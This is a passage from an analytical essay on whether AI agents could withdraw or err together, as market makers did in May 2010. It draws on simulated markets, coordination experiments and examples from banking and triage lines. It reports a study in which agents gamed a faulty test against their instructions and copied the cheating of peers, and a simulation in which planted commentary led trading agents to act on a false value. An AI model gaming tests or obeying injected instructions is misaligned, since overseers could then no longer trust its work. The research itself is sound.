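So far each agent has answered alone. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, let agents watch each other; the journal *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. The program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everybody's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option followed one formula:

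P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The "majority force" β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, an agent joins the majority 50% of the time when β is 0, 60% when it is 1, and 82% when it is 3.75, the value that matches GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while two weaker models never did.

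For most models, the majority force weakens as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence at that size is limited, since the researchers timed only one run with GPT-4 Turbo, and all these models are now more than two years old.

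Other research found that larger groups are more predictable. The research group NERDS (2026) describes experiments by Flint and colleagues in which agents met in random pairs and earned a reward when both picked the same word. Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members had disfavoured when asked alone. As groups grew, their choice of word became more predictable until it was effectively certain, at sizes ranging from two agents to about ten thousand. Flint's agents remember only their own recent meetings, whereas De Marzo's read a list of the whole group, which gets longer as the group grows.

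Agents can also become more accurate as they come to agree. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and found that discussion made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the right answer influenced the others most. This correction requires at least one agent to have the right answer, and on the 17 problems that none of Chen's models solved, no agent in the group would have had it.

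*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents copy bad behaviour from one another. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to write a program that could pass a faulty automatic test only by tricking it, which the instructions forbade. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection, since about a third of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

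Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid's experiments concern copying, not withdrawal. An agent that copies a cheat keeps working and does not make the task harder for its neighbours, whereas a market maker that leaves makes trading riskier for those that stay. The closest the experiments came to a visible exit was an abort note that an honest agent left in the team's record. The note had little effect, as 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without it. It remains untested whether agents would stop because they saw others stop.

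### Whether copies of one model drift apart

Copies of one model do not behave identically, because a language model's output is partly random and each firm writes its own prompts and supplies its own data. A reasonable objection is that these differences could make a thousand copies act like a varied group.

Randomness makes copies of a model differ only slightly. Chen compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors correlated at 0.80 between answers from the same model and at 0.42 between answers from different models. By the formula, nine answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.2 independent answers, and nine answers from different models are equivalent to about 2.1.

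Random choice makes copies of a model act differently only when more than one action is reasonably likely. If each of ten copies independently has a 50% chance of halting, all ten halt together once in 1,024 times. If a more alarming situation raises each copy's chance to 99%, all ten halt together 90% of the time, so random choice gives the least protection in a severe shock.

Developers can make a model's answers more random by raising a setting called temperature. Ballestero and colleagues raised it to each model's maximum, and copies of the same model still matched more often than people did when the goal was to differ. But when the researchers told each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. So the models could diversify, but they needed step-by-step directions to do it well enough.

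The evidence is mixed on whether changing prompts makes agents less alike. Kohli reworded the question and reversed the order of the possible answers, and the effective number stayed at about 2.2. But all nine models received the same new wording, so this does not show what happens when every agent has a different prompt. Ballestero and colleagues came closer to testing that by giving copies 50 different personas, based on the age, occupation and other traits of their human participants. The copies then behaved more like people, but still collided more often than people did. In Vaid's experiments, however, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Different prompts could therefore make copies behave less alike, and a sentence in a widely used template could push thousands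 of agents toward the same behaviour.

Private data can make agents look more independent without making the group more reliable. With ρ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, each agent's error has a shared part with variance 0.3 and a private part with variance 0.7. If each firm adds its own data, and those data are noisy enough to double the private part to 1.4, the correlation falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.7, or 0.18. A thousand agents then count as 5.6 independent ones instead of 3.3, but the variance of their average is still 0.30 because the shared part has not changed.

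Private data lower the floor only if they replace something the agents share. A firm with its own price feed can keep quoting when the public feed runs late, as it did on 6 May 2010, but a firm that adds private research to the public feed still has to decide whether to trust the feed's prices.

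## What simulated markets show about AI agents under stress

The fourth premise, that agents whose errors correlate in calm conditions will also exit or err together under stress, needs its own evidence. Market records cannot yet provide enough, because language-model agents do too little of the trading. Researchers therefore use simulated markets, where they can fix what an asset is worth, choose who trades it and repeat the same shock many times. Their results conflict on why agents act together. Researchers attribute it to the models that agents share in some studies, but to the automatic rules that make agents cut risk in one detailed simulation.

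### One false story for every agent

Ross and colleagues measured how similar agents' trading decisions were by splitting each trade into two parts. If a share trades at $100 and is worth $120, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The remainder reflects everything else, such as the recent price trend or analysts' comments. If the remainders correlate across agents, they leave a correlation floor.

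Seven language models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the trend, volatility and analysts' views. Among the 21 pairs of models, remainders correlated more strongly when the models scored higher on general tests unrelated to finance. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation. Adding more models could at best cut the variance by about half, from 0.021 for a single model to a floor of 0.010.

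The 21 pairs are weaker evidence for the link with capability than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could shift many of the results. Weaker models may also correlate less because their answers are noisier. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes sensible reactions to trends and comments that every model saw, so a high correlation does not necessarily mean that the models share mistakes.

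They then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through, and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of a single model traded alongside noise traders, simulated participants that buy and sell at random. After each round the price changed by this rule:

new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) ÷ number of agents

As language models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When language models did all the trading, the average gap between the two was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously for a given gap, so it corrected the price most slowly. The agents' similar behavior did no harm here because they had accurate information.

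The next experiment added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in each round. With generic, mixed commentary, every order still moved the price toward the true value. In the other version, all eight pieces said that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. Only 68% of the Gemini model's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price toward the true value. The average gap between price and true value grew with the language models' share of the market, and when they did all the trading, it was five to seven times the gap with noise traders alone.

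That multiple is larger than the false story alone would explain. If the price starts at 100, noise traders leave it there on average while the value moves to 120 and then 90, so the average gap is at least 10. Agents that only took 30% off the fair value would leave a gap of about 31, or three times as much. Either the agents overreacted or the multiple refers to a smaller baseline, but the direction of the effect is clear either way. Because the commentary included an instruction, the experiment measured obedience as well as judgment, and a misleading news story with no instruction might do less damage.

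The experiment tests shared error, not withdrawal. The simulated market maker kept its spread fixed at 0.5% around the price throughout each run, so liquidity could not disappear however wrong the agents were. The traders came closest to stopping together when they ran out of cash or holdings. They all started with the same amounts of each, so they tended to run out of one or the other at similar times, and an agent without cash stops buying whichever language model it uses. Ross and colleagues identify these equal starting portfolios as the main source of behaviour that agents shared across model families.

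### Less herding, but also less variety

Ross's agents went wrong because they all read the same text. People in markets also go wrong by copying one another, but language models seem to do this less. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding using language models instead of people. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their own private information instead of market trends. Wider use of AI investment advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

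In other versions of the experiment, Hansen and Lee got the models to herd when herding was the best choice, and the models also showed some human biases. De Marzo and colleagues' agents converged on whatever the majority had chosen, which seems to contradict the main result, but those agents had no private information and were choosing between meaningless options, so they gave up nothing by converging.

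Agents that don't copy one another can still behave alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models usually traded close to an asset's fundamental value and seldom produced the booms and busts that human subjects do. But the models' final portfolios varied less in value than people's did, which the paper interprets as less variety in strategy.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated market departed from rationality in pronounced, human-like ways. It attributes these tendencies to what language models learned from human writing about finance. It also found that the agents' trades followed their stated expectations very closely, because the frictions that slow people down were absent. People who reach the same conclusion at the same time may act on it hours or weeks apart, but agents without that delay could all trade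 as soon as their forecasts change.

Herding experiments also give each participant a separate private signal. In practice, many agents may get their supposedly private analysis from one model or one data feed. A thousand agents could then ignore the crowd, trust their own analysis and sell at the same moment. The Federal Reserve's result is therefore reassuring about agents copying each other, but it provides little evidence about how they would react to a common trigger.

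### Risk rules that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* attributes the problem to shared automation. It simulates clients whose AI agents invest their savings in cash and shares of 20 large American companies. The underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real prices between 1990 and 2022, which the simulation reshuffles in blocks of about 20 days. The agents' trades then move prices further.

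Each agent's view of which shares will do well depends partly on its model provider and partly on the client's circumstances. The agent updates the client's target portfolio only when the client starts a conversation, which happens more often after large price moves, but it runs a risk check every day. Half of the agents aim to keep volatility below a target, so if estimated volatility is twice the target, they halve the client's exposure to shares. Thirty percent of agents follow a second rule, which halves exposure once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. The agents are formulas rather than real language models, but the correlation between their views is set to match measurements of real models.

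The paper calculates how many independent decision-makers the agents' views are worth when there are very many clients:

effective number = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the part of the variation in views specific to each client, and c is the part of the models' views that all providers share. H measures market concentration and is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H 0.66. With c = 0.48 and h = 0.4, the effective number is 2.0. Splitting the market among countless providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5.

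The figure of 2.0 uses a value of c taken from Ross and colleagues' correlation floor, so it is not independent support for them. The figure also depends on h, which is assumed. If 80% of the variation were specific to the client, the effective number would be about 6.

The main measure of harm is how far agents push down the whole market over five days, taken at the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Losses grew more slowly than adoption. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the risk.

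To isolate the effect of automation, the paper compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents' worst-case falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the older advisers', depending on how much of the market the agents managed. Each estimate comes from three simulated histories. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

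Concentration did not make these falls worse. When agents acted boldly on their views, the worst-case fall was smaller with a single provider (1.44%) than with independent views (2.05%). Part of the reason is that views about which shares will do well mostly shift money from one share to another, and in the model the price effect of a trade grows with the square root of the orders that the market has yet to absorb.

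Suppose prices move with the square root of net orders, and agents sell one unit each of shares A and B. With no earlier orders, each price falls by √1 = 1. If a shared view has already led agents to buy four units of A and sell four of B, the same sales take A from √4 to √3 and B from −√4 to −√5. The prices then fall by only 0.27 and 0.24, about a quarter as much. When the paper instead made price effects proportional to orders, the apparent benefit of concentration became indistinguishable from zero, though concentration still did no visible harm to the market as a whole.

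Shared views did harm individual shares. Making agents act more boldly raised the largest distortions in single shares from 3.90% to 4.85% but left market-wide selling almost unchanged. The paper also simulated 240 economies with randomly chosen settings and tried to predict market-wide falls from earlier data. An index based on the agents' combined trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in these falls, while provider concentration explained none. Varying the risk rules also reduced the falls, but adding providers did not.

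The agents' selling caused little further selling. Even in a harsher version, where every agent had a risk rule, agents managed up to 20% of the market and price effects were proportional to orders, the estimated feedback reached only 0.06 on a scale where 1 means runaway growth. Feedback of that size would enlarge a fall by about 6%. Volatility therefore acts mainly as a common trigger in this simulation. But the simulation moves one day at a time, so it cannot show cascades that last for minutes.

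The paper also replayed seven real market declines with the agents added. The last two columns show how many percentage points the agents added to the total fall.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Added by agents with 5% of the market | Added by agents with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge-fund crisis | 25.3% | 1.67 | 2.53 |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −0.98 | −1.48 |
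| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.40 | 1.78 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 6.10 | 8.58 |
| 2022 decline | 17.8% | −0.38 | −0.15 |

Whether the agents made a fall worse depended more on its speed than its depth. In 2020 they would have deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, from 39.7% to about 48%. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

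The estimate for 2020 may be too high. The paper cites a figure that investors with up to $2 trillion already used some form of volatility management, and their selling presumably contributed to the real fall. The replay treats that fall as an outside shock and then adds more selling of the same kind. It also assumes, as a scenario rather than a forecast, that agents manage a tenth of the market.

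These agents leave the market by selling shares, so the simulation models mass selling rather than the withdrawal of liquidity. A formula makes prices more sensitive to trades as volatility rises, but no market maker decides whether to stay. The agents' volatility rule still resembles the limits in market makers' programs. Agents that share a rule can act together without sharing a view of the market, as can twenty market makers with the same limit.

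### The case for blaming the shared model

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, see the foundation model itself as the source of danger. In their monograph, they treat a bad update, or an attack that works on every copy of a model, as a shock that hits all its users at once.

Suppose a shared model fails in 1% of periods and every agent loses 100 each time, in addition to independent losses that average 1. Each agent's expected loss is 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. The monograph measures risk by the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For a very large group, the average loss per agent in those cases is 100 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 + 1 = 21. Without the shared failure it would be 1, because the independent losses average out.

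Like the correlation floor, this loss does not shrink as the group grows. The calculation cannot show how often shared models fail or whether a failure would make agents exit. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and leave measuring real systems as an open problem.

They also concede that agents can move together without sharing a model. In one extension, each agent's harm depends partly on the average harm of the others. If λ is the fraction of that average that an agent passes on, the group's average becomes

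average harm = average independent harm ÷ (1 − λ)

With an independent harm of 1, average harm is 1.25 when λ is 0.2 and 5 when λ is 0.8. If agents defer to one another more under stress and λ rises by that much, average harm quadruples, even if every agent runs a different model. Using more providers would not remove this risk. The monograph assumes that deference rises under stress. Hansen and Lee's finding that language models rely mainly on private information gives some reason to doubt this, but their experiments replicated laboratory studies, not market crises.

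Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, look for the shared cause inside the models. A trading model first turns raw market data into internal features, then combines them into a forecast. Two models with the same features can combine them differently, and so disagree on most days, but still have the same blind spots. If neither has a feature that distinguishes a faulty price feed from a real crash, both may treat the fault as a crash. Qiu and Han suggest that when models' features are similar enough, their disagreement shrinks under stress, even if the models are not identical.

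Their traders choose positions by a formula that balances the forecast against risk. Once a position has settled, and if it is below the trader's limit, it equals

position = forecast return ÷ (risk aversion × volatility²)

If estimated volatility halves during a calm period, a trader's position quadruples. If the estimate then returns to its old level, the trader has to sell three-quarters of its position. Every trader in the model uses the same volatility estimate, so they all face pressure to sell at the same time. Shared features may give traders similar positions beforehand, but a shared risk rule triggers the selling, much as in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*.

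Qiu and Han propose a good test of their idea. They would subject two groups of traders to large shocks and compare the results. In normal times, forecasts would vary as much within one group as within the other, but the traders' internal features would be similar in one group and varied in the other. The paper reports no results from this experiment, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) argue that AI adoption itself erodes market depth. Their model combines the share of investors using AI, the correlation between AI signals, and feedback from prices to the real value of companies. They estimate that these factors increase extreme losses by 18% to 54%.

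The claim about depth conflicts with the model's definitions. The model defines λ as price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price, and λ falls as adoption rises because market makers can partly predict correlated orders. Using Meng and Chen's estimates for adoption (70%) and correlation (0.6), price impact would be about 8% lower than without AI if the shared noise were as large as the asset's own volatility. Lower price impact normally means a deeper market. Losses in the model are larger because it divides the feedback by this smaller λ, not because market makers withdraw.

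Meng and Chen also ran a simulation with 500 institutional investors. The largest market decline was 13.8% when 10% of the investors used AI with weakly correlated signals, and 39.8% when 90% used AI with strongly correlated signals. Adoption and correlation both differ between these two cases, so the comparison does not show the effect of adoption alone.

Meng and Chen's evidence from real markets comes from the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American investment managers. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, and reached 0.131 during the pandemic in 2020. Much of this period predates widespread use of language models, and the growth of index investing could also make portfolios more alike, although they try to control for it. Quarterly holdings cannot show whether anybody stopped quoting for an hour, and their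 figures for spreads and intraday trading come from their market model rather than real markets.

The two April papers also make different predictions about stress. Qiu and Han expect AI traders to disagree less in a crisis. Meng and Chen expect them to be about equally alike in calm and stressful periods, because the likeness comes from training. In Meng and Chen's data, the spread of returns among managers that disclosed using AI was 8% larger under stress than in calm periods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits their prediction better than Qiu and Han's, but quarterly data covering few crises are a weak test.

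### Where the disagreement comes from

The studies give agents different things to share and measure different kinds of harm.

| Study | What the agents share | What decides when they cut risk | Measure of harm | Liquidity suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | A language model and market commentary | The language model, within cash and holding limits | Gap between price and true value | Fixed spread |
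| *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* | Part of their views, a volatility estimate and risk rules | Fixed rules | Fall in the whole market over five days | A formula that thins the market as volatility rises |
| Nagaraj and Lee | A model that can fail for everyone | No trading decision | Average harm in the worst cases | None |
| Qiu and Han | Internal features and a volatility estimate | A formula | Crashes and falls, with no results yet | A maker that charges more as its holdings grow |
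| Meng and Chen | Errors in their signals | A formula | Extreme gaps between price and value | A maker whose prices respond more to orders when volatility rises |

Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish shared views about particular shares from shared views about the whole market. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, agents normally agree or disagree about which shares to prefer, and a shared mistake about this moves money around within the market. A shared belief that the whole market will fall has a different effect, which the paper tested by making some agents too pessimistic for five days.

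When the false pessimism reached every provider, agents pushed the market down by about 1.2% regardless of concentration. When it affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%. Concentration therefore matters greatly when a single model fails, as Nagaraj and Lee argue, but makes no difference when all models make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues' finding that models from different companies are alike suggests that mistakes shared by all models deserve attention too.

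The other source of conflict is how each study models the decision to leave. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* finds that fixed rules cause the exits, but it could hardly have shown that language models cause them, because its simulation lets only the rules order an exit. Nagaraj and Lee assume a shared failure and derive its consequences. Neither result shows which cause is more common in practice.

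The automation account is more convincing where firms put fixed limits around their agents. It matches what share traders told American regulators about May 2010, when many of them pulled back after reaching their own risk limits. A firm that switches to another language model but keeps the industry's usual volatility limit still has the same trigger for withdrawal. If firms instead let language models decide when to stop, the model itself becomes the risk rule. The two explanations then merge, because similarity between models would directly affect withdrawal.

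### Project Logos and the missing market maker

Comparing language models with fixed rules in the same market would help to settle the dispute. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is preparing such a comparison with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Their *Project Logos* (2026) will give the same portfolio decisions to language-model agents and rule-based agents, and observe how each group interprets information, allocates money and responds to limits. According to the project's poster, BIS also wants to find out what makes agents act alike, whether stress strengthens that tendency, and which interventions change their behaviour.

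The project was still under way when BIS updated its description on 4 June 2026, and the description includes no findings. BIS plans a working prototype and a report. The agents will manage portfolios, so the project should provide more evidence about agents selling together than about bids and offers disappearing.

None of these simulations has a language model act as a market maker that can stop quoting. Qiu and Han's design comes closest on the supply side, since its market maker demands better prices as its unsold holdings grow. But a formula sets those prices and limits how much they respond to holdings, and the market maker never leaves the market.

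A direct test would let perhaps twenty language-model market makers widen their spreads, reduce their offers or leave. Researchers could give them the same model or different ones, and a common loss limit or varied limits. If makers with different models and a common limit left together, the limit would be the likely cause. The shared model would be the likely cause if makers with varied limits left together only when they had the same model. Researchers could then remove one maker through a simulated software fault to see whether the others react to its absence. The existing simulations support the fourth premise for joint error, and for joint selling under shared rules, but they do not test it for language models that supply liquidity.

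## How far the comparison holds for AI agents outside trading

Most AI agents work outside trading. They answer customers, write software and check documents, and some now act on people's accounts. The fifth premise of the argument from markets to AI agents is that these agents could also fail together and do serious harm. Whether this is true depends on why they would stop and whether anyone could take over in time.

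### What withdrawal means for an AI agent

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI that informs a person's decisions and AI that acts on its own decisions. A person can still decide if an advisory system stops, though with less help, but if an acting agent stops, its task goes undone until someone notices.

An acting agent can stop in several ways, and each has a rough counterpart in markets.

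| How the agent stops | Usual cause | Closest market counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses a task | The developer trained the model to decline such requests | Firms that did not want to trade on 6 May 2010 even if the prices were real |
| It halts on low confidence | The situation is unfamiliar, or the data look wrong | Firms that doubted their price feeds that day |
| It hands over to a person | A rule sends difficult or risky cases to staff | Firms that switched off automated quoting in October 2014 and traded by hand |
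| It reaches a spending or safety limit | The firm capped what the agent may do | A market maker that reaches its position or loss limit |
| It loses its model provider | Servers fail, or an update goes wrong | An exchange outage |

The last row is an outage. The other four are withdrawals, because the agent is working and following a rule or a trained habit.

Agents can also withdraw partially, as a market maker does when it widens its spread. An agent close to its spending limit might switch to a cheaper and weaker model. An unsure agent might qualify its answer so heavily that the user learns nothing from it. Partial withdrawals would be harder for operators to count than refusals, because their logs would show a completed task.

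How many agents stop together depends partly on who set the rule. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it for a purpose, and a user uses the result. A tendency to refuse comes from the developer and can affect every product built on the model. A handover rule often comes from a deployer and affects all of that deployer's customers. Users are more likely to set spending limits themselves, so these should vary the most. Reed and colleagues add that companies in the chain often don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons. A hospital could therefore have the same handover rule as every other hospital in its region without knowing it.

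The record of market makers supports a comparison with AI agents that stop acting because they reach the same limits or have the same doubts. It is a poor guide to agents that stay active and all make the same mistake, because those agents have not withdrawn. Measurements of how similar language models' mistakes are provide better evidence about that kind of failure.

A firm can turn a wave of handovers into a wave of wrong answers by changing one setting. Suppose its agents must hand over any case in which their confidence is below 90%. A new situation that confuses all of them then produces many handovers at once. If the firm lowers the threshold to 50%, the same situation produces many wrong answers instead, because the agents are still confused.

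### Four conditions for harm

Joint withdrawal is most dangerous when four conditions hold:

1. The agents supply much of a service that people need.
2. One stress reaches most of the agents.
3. Each exit puts a burden on those who remain.
4. Replacements arrive too slowly.

A simple formula connects them:

backlog = (demand × a × f − spare capacity) × time until replacements arrive

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests an hour, agents handle 80% of them, and half of the agents stop. If staff can absorb 100 extra requests an hour and replacing the agents takes three hours, the backlog reaches (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 100) × 3 = 900 requests. If only a tenth of the agents stop, staff can absorb the 80 extra requests an hour, and no backlog forms. A service can therefore cope with many small withdrawals without any sign that a larger one would cause a backlog.

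The first, second and fourth conditions are necessary, since the backlog stays small if a, f or the waiting time is close to zero. The third is not necessary, because a common trigger can remove every agent at once even if no agent's exit burdens the others. Such burdens matter when the first stress reaches only some agents, because f can then grow over time.

The US stock market met all four conditions for part of the afternoon of 6 May 2010. In April 2025, market makers in S&P 500 futures made smaller offers but kept replacing them, so f stayed low by this measure and trading continued at a higher cost.

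The formula counts requests but does not measure the harm each delay causes. It would count 900 late replies about parking permits, which are a nuisance, the same as 900 late replies to people with chest pain, some of whom would die.

### How much authority agents have in finance

Finance has some of the best data on the first condition. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey of the industry's use of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked about agents. The table gives shares of those 105 firms.

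| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |
| Automated messages to customers, now | 16% |
| Automated messages to customers, now or within a year | 34% |
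| Trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, now or within a year | At most 9% for any one use |

Only about two of the 105 firms used broadly autonomous agents. The 46% whose agents acted within set rules matter more for withdrawal, because the programs that pulled back in 2010 weren't broadly autonomous either. They traded within rules that people had written, including the limits at which they stopped. The 22% whose agents needed approval matter too, since such an agent stops whenever nobody is free to give it.

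These percentages are shares of firms rather than of work, so a large bank counts the same as a small insurer, and a firm with one minor agent counts the same as a firm with thousands. The firms also reported on themselves, and those that completed a long survey may not be typical.

Other surveys found fewer firms using agents, though one reported far more autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would mean about 58% of all firms gave agents autonomy, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of this gap probably arises because the surveys define autonomy differently, since an agent that acts within fixed rules has some autonomy but not broad autonomy. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of firms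 were experimenting with agents, but only around 21% had gone beyond pilots.

Trading firms have been especially cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue.

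The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, reached a similar view. In March 2026 it saw little evidence that finance had adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, but expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee judged in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. It also warned that agents could destabilise the system even if each did what its owner intended.

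The first condition therefore does not yet hold for most critical financial services, but that could change quickly. Breeden noted that the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. These rates are equivalent to about threefold and eightfold growth a year. Firms may grant authority more slowly than developers improve models, but *The Mills Review*, written for the FCA, finds that firms are already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

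### Consumer agents and a run on a bank

If AI agents that manage customers' deposits all move them out of a bank together, the bank loses funding, much as a market loses liquidity when market makers withdraw. This can happen even if no agent makes a mistake. The Financial Policy Committee warned that common responses to information or incentives could speed up deposit movements and leave banks and authorities less time to react.

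An invented bank has £10 billion of deposits and £2 billion of ready cash. Agents manage 30% of the deposits, and the depositors have told them to find the best interest rate. A rival bank offers 0.5 percentage points more. If every agent moves its depositor's money when the gap reaches 0.5 points, £3 billion leaves and the bank runs out of cash. If the agents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 points in steps of 0.1, half of them move, and the bank can pay out the £1.5 billion. It can also pay if agents manage only 10% of deposits, even if they move all of that money.

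The third condition holds strongly here. A bank that runs short of cash has to sell bonds or other assets, perhaps at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. According to California's bank regulator, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. That run happened without AI agents. Agents could shorten such a run from a day to minutes, and could also withdraw money for customers who would not have heard the news in time.

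Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to panic, since they would get their money back if the bank failed. It does much less to stop agents that move money to earn higher interest. The bank could match the rival's offer, which would cost £50 million a year if it paid the extra 0.5 percentage points on all its deposits. But the bank would have little time to decide if agents compared rates every minute.

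Money that leaves one bank arrives at another, so replacement funding exists. The receiving bank could lend it back, or the central bank could lend against good collateral. The fourth condition therefore depends on whether these loans take minutes or days to arrange. When market makers withdraw, their capital does not pass to a rival in this way, so the banking system is in a better position than a market with an empty order book.

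The first condition is not currently met. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, and that agents might move idle cash into higher-interest accounts. But a poll reported in Ingham's *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (2026) found that few people would let an AI assistant move their savings. The committee also noted that companies had recently launched consumer agents in other countries and that some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

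### Too many handovers for too few staff

Handing a case to a person is the usual safeguard when an agent is unsure, but it works only while staff can keep up with the handovers.

Suppose a medical telephone line receives 1,000 calls an hour. AI agents sort the callers by urgency and pass 10% of them, or 100 an hour, to nurses, who can handle 120. An unfamiliar illness then starts to spread, and the agents pass on 40% of callers, so the nurses fall behind by 280 callers an hour. After three hours, 840 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven hours.

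A handover by one agent leaves the other agents' work unchanged but burdens the nurses and the callers. Some callers ring again. If a quarter of the people waiting call back each hour, and agents hand over 40% of those calls as well, the queue after three hours is about 930 instead of 840. This feedback is mild compared with the cascades possible among market makers. Most of the harm comes from the common trigger and the shortage of nurses.

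Better agents can make the shortage worse. Suppose the agents improve until they normally hand over only 2% of calls, and the service cuts its staff to match, leaving enough nurses to handle 24 callers an hour. The service would look more efficient on ordinary days, but the same illness would now leave 1,128 people waiting after three hours, and the last of them would wait 47 hours.

Nearby services might lend nurses if only one telephone line had the problem, but services that all used the same vendor's agent and handover rule would need help at the same time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a related concern about finance. Members of the expert group, which the Bank convened, discussed whether agents might make decisions too quickly for existing methods of escalation and oversight.

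Joint withdrawal may also turn back into joint error when the staff who take over are overloaded. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI system's suggestions may stop using their own judgment and simply approve them. A nurse with 840 people waiting has a strong reason to accept whatever the agent suggested.

In this example, withdrawing is probably a safer failure than continuing, provided the nurses see the most urgent callers first. If the agents had sorted the 300 extra cases an hour without help, they might have sent seriously ill people home.

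### When a provider fails

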